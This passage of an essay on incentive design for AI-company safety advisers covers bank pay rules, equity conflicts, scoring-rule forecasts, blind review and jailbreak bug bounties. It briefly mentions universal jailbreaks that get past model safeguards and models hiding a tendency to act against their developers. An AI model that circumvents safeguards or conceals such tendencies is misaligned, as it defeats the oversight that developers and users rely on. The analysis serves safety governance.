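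In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) Rulebook's *Remuneration* now requires banks to pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their own function, regardless of how well the business they control is doing. Non-executive directors directly oversee the pay of senior risk officers. The PRA's *Remuneration* (2025) adds that risk staff should have significant input into a colleague's bonus if they are worried about the risks that colleague took.

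At OpenAI, the equivalent would be for the board's Safety and Security Committee, instead of the executives, to set the pay and renew the terms of the Safety Advisory Group's members. The advisory group would also have some say in the launch team's bonuses.

Some evidence suggests that strong risk officers reduce losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed, and had less downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The published version, which covers 1995–2010, finds that high scorers also had fewer bad loans during the crisis. The link may arise because cautious banks appoint strong risk officers, although the 2010 version controls for fixed differences between banks.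 The score also covers the whole organisation of risk management, so it can't isolate the effect of independent pay.

Creating a committee doesn't seem to be enough. *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) found that banks did not become less risky on average after their boards set up a risk committee.

The British rules also leave risk officers with a financial stake in the whole bank. Their performance pay must partly reflect the bank's overall results, and at least half of a highly paid risk officer's bonus must be in shares or similar instruments. Blocking one trade hardly moves a large bank's share price, but blocking a flagship model could move the share price of a company that sells little except AI by several percent. Copying the bank rules would therefore leave AI safety staff with a conflict of interest from their equity.

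### Exchanging shares for cash

The company could ask advisers to give up their shares. In the earlier equity example, their advice would then go from too bold to slightly too cautious.

Selling the shares also makes the adviser look more or less hard for flaws, depending on when they could have sold. The adviser in the first example, who is 90 percent confident in a model, is again deciding whether to run the test that takes $10,000 worth of effort.

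| Adviser's shares | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| Gain $100,000 at launch, when the adviser can sell | $9,000 |
| None | $19,500 |
| Locked in, and lose $100,000 after a failure | $25,500 |

An adviser who can sell their shares at launch doesn't run the test, because an alarm would cost them the gain from the launch. Giving up the shares removes this disincentive. But an adviser who must hold shares until the outcome is known has more reason to look for problems than an adviser without shares, so a long lock-up may improve safety more than divestment, at least where a failure would lower the share price.

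A company could replace staff's unvested shares with a fixed amount of cash, paid on the dates the shares would have vested. British regulators allow something similar when a banker leaves for a senior public post in financial policy. The bank can ask to convert the unvested shares into other instruments or, in "wholly exceptional cases", into a cash claim with the same deferral and clawback terms. The regulators treat this as an exception because they normally want bankers to share the bank's long-term risks.

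The exchange could be expensive for an AI company. A researcher who expects $2 million of shares to double before they vest will see $2 million in cash as half the pay, and a competitor will still offer equity. The company would also have to settle the exchange when it hires people. Otherwise a researcher could switch to cash just before recommending against a launch, and keep the shares whenever the launch looked likely.

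The company still needs something to reward. The British rule refers to objectives linked to the control function, but someone has to choose them. Rewarding staff for finishing testing by the launch date would recreate the FDA's bonus.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

An adviser's job is largely to estimate probabilities, so the company could pay for accurate ones. A **scoring rule** sets the payment from the forecast and what then happened. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, use the quadratic rule, which takes twice the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. For a forecast *r* that a release will go well, rescaled to pay between nothing and $100,000, it becomes

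$100,000 × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] after a success, and $100,000 × (1 − *r*²) after a failure.

An adviser who is privately 80 percent confident can then expect:

| Forecast | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| 80% | $96,000 | $36,000 | $84,000 |
| 95% | $99,750 | $9,750 | $81,750 |
| 100% | $100,000 | $0 | $80,000 |

Staff earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but forecasts *r* loses an average of $100,000 × (*p* − *r*)² compared with forecasting *p*.

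Under the same formula, small lies cost an adviser little. An adviser who is 99 percent sure that a model is safe but reports 99.9 percent exposes the company to ten times the reported risk and loses only about $8 in expected pay. Under a logarithmic rule on the same scale, that lie would cost about $1,400. However, if the model then caused a disaster, the adviser would owe about $690,000 under the logarithmic rule. Limited liability forbids this unless the company has first paid the adviser at least that much.

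Other motives easily outweigh these sums. Suppose the company releases a model when the forecast is 80 percent or more, and an adviser who is 70 percent confident would gain $100,000 on their shares from a launch. Raising the forecast to 80 percent costs them $1,000. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows that a forecaster with a stake in the decision will be honest only if the payment makes up for decisions they dislike. Here that would mean paying about $100,000 extra for every forecast that stopped a launch. Dealing with the shares first would be simpler.

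### When the forecast decides the release

A more basic problem remains even if the adviser has no shares. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the company can check only forecasts about the option it chose. The forecast also affects that choice.

In an example from their 2014 paper, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy and pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. That forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert agrees about wind but privately gives solar only one-third. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and pays the expert nothing, because the expert hasn't improved the wind forecast. If the expert pretends that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn money for correcting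 the solar forecast.

If the company pays for forecasts only after a release, advisers have a reason to get the model launched. An adviser who is 50 percent confident of success earns nothing by saying so, because the model isn't released, but can expect $66,000 by reporting 80 percent. The company could remove the reason to exaggerate by paying a flat $84,000 whenever it released nothing, which is the average pay for an honest forecast of 80 percent. But pay would then depend on outcomes again. Compared with no release, an adviser who forecasts 80 percent would gain $12,000 if the release succeeded and lose $48,000 if it failed.

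In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this is unavoidable when a company always follows the recommendation. Apart from technical exceptions, a pay rule makes an honest recommendation the adviser's best choice only if it amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. Such a rule can reward honesty about the project's expected value, but not about the probability of a particular disaster.

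Alternatively, the company can decide by a lottery whose odds depend on the forecast. Chen and colleagues show that honesty can be the adviser's best policy if every option has some chance of being chosen whatever the forecast. The company then divides the normal payment by the probability of the option it took, as *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) also describes. Suppose a poor forecast leaves a 1 percent chance of release. If the lottery picks release, the company pays a hundred times the normal amount, up to $10 million. The larger payment offsets the small chance of release, so an adviser who is 50 percent confident expects $75,000 for saying so and $66,000 for reporting 80 percent.

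A company might accept such a lottery for small changes to a product, but using one for a dangerous model would be reckless. If the adviser sees a 10 percent chance of disaster, the lottery creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster just to give the adviser a reason to forecast honestly. Cutting the chance of release to one in a million would raise the largest payment to $100 billion. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that people often can't commit to taking bad actions at random.

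Hudson suggests using two or more forecasters and paying each for being more accurate than the others. If they all know the same facts, none of them gains by steering the company towards a predictable option, because the others could predict it equally well.

Advisers with private evidence are a harder case, because an adviser who knows about a danger can earn more by letting the release go ahead. Suppose the company releases a model if two advisers' forecasts average at least 80 percent. One adviser reports 90 percent, and the other has found a problem and is only 50 percent confident. An honest forecast would stop the release and earn the second adviser nothing. If the second adviser reports 70 percent instead, the company releases the model and the adviser earns $12,000 on average for being closer to the truth than the colleague.

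### Forecasts of later tests

Oesterheld and Conitzer also give an example in which the company avoids the difficulty by scoring forecasts of evidence it will see whatever it decides. An adviser could forecast whether outside testers will break a model's safeguards within a week, or whether monitors will raise an alarm while the company's own staff use the model. Those results arrive before the public release, so the company can score the forecast even if it decides not to launch. However, it still has to run the tests when the forecast is bad.

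Scoring forecasts also produces far more data. Fifty questions about each of twelve models make 600 scored forecasts a year, compared with at most twelve release outcomes, many of which will not be known for years.

Paying for such forecasts gives advisers some reason to look for flaws, because better-informed people forecast more accurately. If outside testers will eventually find any flaw, the $10,000 test above raises forecasting pay by about $2,600 for an adviser who is 90 percent confident. That gain is small, but a success bonus of $300,000 lowers the value of the same test by $13,500.

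The forecasts are only as useful as the tests. An adviser can accurately predict whether a model will pass a biology test but still misjudge whether it would help a real attacker. An adviser who runs the test can influence the result, so somebody else should run it. An adviser who has found a flaw can also earn full pay by predicting with certainty that the testers will find it, without helping anyone fix it first.

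### Judging the advice before the result

The company could also have reviewers directly judge whether the adviser's reasoning was sound. They would receive the file as it stood when the adviser made the recommendation, including the test results, the stated probability and the reasons.

They should do this without knowing what happened next. **Outcome bias** is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, with only 20 people in their first experiment. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated that experiment with 692 people, using medical decisions and showing different outcomes to different participants, and found the bias again. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, 46 people judged decisions with both good and bad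 outcomes, and the outcome affected their ratings in all four dilemmas.

Outcome bias probably causes some of the career loss from a failed release. If it raised the adviser's loss from $400,000 to $500,000, the cutoff without a bonus would rise from 80 to 83 percent.

News of a serious failure would reach most reviewers, so the practical way to keep them from knowing the outcome is to review the advice before the launch. Reviewers can then also judge advice against a release as easily as advice in favour, which isn't possible when pay depends on outcomes.

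A review can correct either boldness or timidity, but a large correction is expensive. Suppose leadership wants advisers to recommend any release they are more than 50 percent confident in. An adviser who is 60 percent confident expects to lose $100,000 in career value by recommending the release. If reviewers approve 80 percent of advice that follows the rule and 20 percent of advice that breaks it, the award for approved advice must be about $167,000 to offset that loss. The company would also pay the award for most objections that follow the rule.

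The reviewers see only what the adviser wrote down, so good writing can make a weak case look strong, and a hunch like the one OpenAI's testers had about GPT-4o may look weak even when it is right. Reviewers who trained in the same field may also share the adviser's blind spots. So the company should still investigate failures and use them to improve the reviewers' standards, even if the failures don't affect the adviser's pay.

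### Paying for flaws

The remaining option is to pay people for flaws they can demonstrate. Software companies have long offered such rewards, known as bug bounties, and some AI companies now offer them for **universal jailbreaks**, single methods that get past a model's safeguards on a range of dangerous questions.

Bug bounty coverage was patchy in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Anthropic paid up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak in high-risk areas, DeepSeek had no programme, and Google's programme for reporting abuse excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI has since expanded its bounties. In March 2026, it began accepting reports of serious abuse and safety risks that aren't conventional security holes (OpenAI, *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, 2026). In July, it made its biology programme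 permanent and private and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

Most rewards are much smaller. The news site DIGIT counted two payments, averaging $500, in the first few days of the public safety programme. An average of $500 is less than two hours' pay at the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness.

A bounty doesn't require anyone to release the model or wait for harm. Outsiders can also claim it, and their careers don't depend on the company's leadership. If safety staff could claim one too, a $50,000 bounty would add $3,000 to the value of the $10,000 test for an adviser who is 90 percent confident. The bounty would have to be about $67,000 to make the test worthwhile for someone on the $300,000 success bonus.

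Bounties favour flaws that are easy to prove. A tester can show that a jailbreak gets a model to answer the questions in a preset challenge. It is much harder to prove that a model has a hidden tendency to act against its developers, or that it will slowly make lonely users more dependent. A researcher who spends six months on a careful search and finds nothing gets no bounty, although leadership may need to know that result.

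Finders can also choose when to report. Someone who found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in June 2026 could have doubled the reward by waiting until July, provided nobody else found it first. Staff who build the safeguards could also leave a flaw in place and claim the reward for it later. A company would have to exclude them from the rewards, or at least pay them nothing for flaws in their own work.

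### Comparing the four with a success bonus

To allow a direct comparison, the table uses the adviser from the first example, who has no shares and whose confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across cases. The last column gives the value of the $10,000 test when the adviser is 90 percent confident.

| Pay on top of salary | Releases recommended | Quality of advice | Value of the test |
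|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 success bonus | 50 in 100 | Bolder, with no reward for explaining doubts | $6,000 |
| None | 20 in 100 | Honest, but still cautious for career reasons | $19,500 |
| Forecasts of later tests | About 20 in 100 | More accurate on whatever the tests measure | $22,100 |
| Review before launch | Closer to leadership's standard | Better argued and documented | Higher if reviewers notice a missing test |
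| $50,000 bounty | About 20 in 100 | More known flaws, but no overall judgement | $22,500 |

Only the success bonus and the review are meant to change how often advisers recommend a release. The review pushes them towards a standard of evidence, so it can't keep their recommendations at a chosen rate if the models get better or worse.

A company that still wanted bolder advice could combine some of these payments. With the success bonus, neither the forecasting pay nor the bounty alone would make the $10,000 test worthwhile for the adviser. Together they raise the test's value to the adviser from $6,000 to about $11,600, so the adviser runs it. This works because flaws are fairly common in the example. If the adviser were 99.9 percent sure that a model was safe, the bounty would add $30 to the test's value and the forecasting pay would add less than $1. For dangers that rare, the company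 would do better to make the test compulsory and pay someone a salary to run it.
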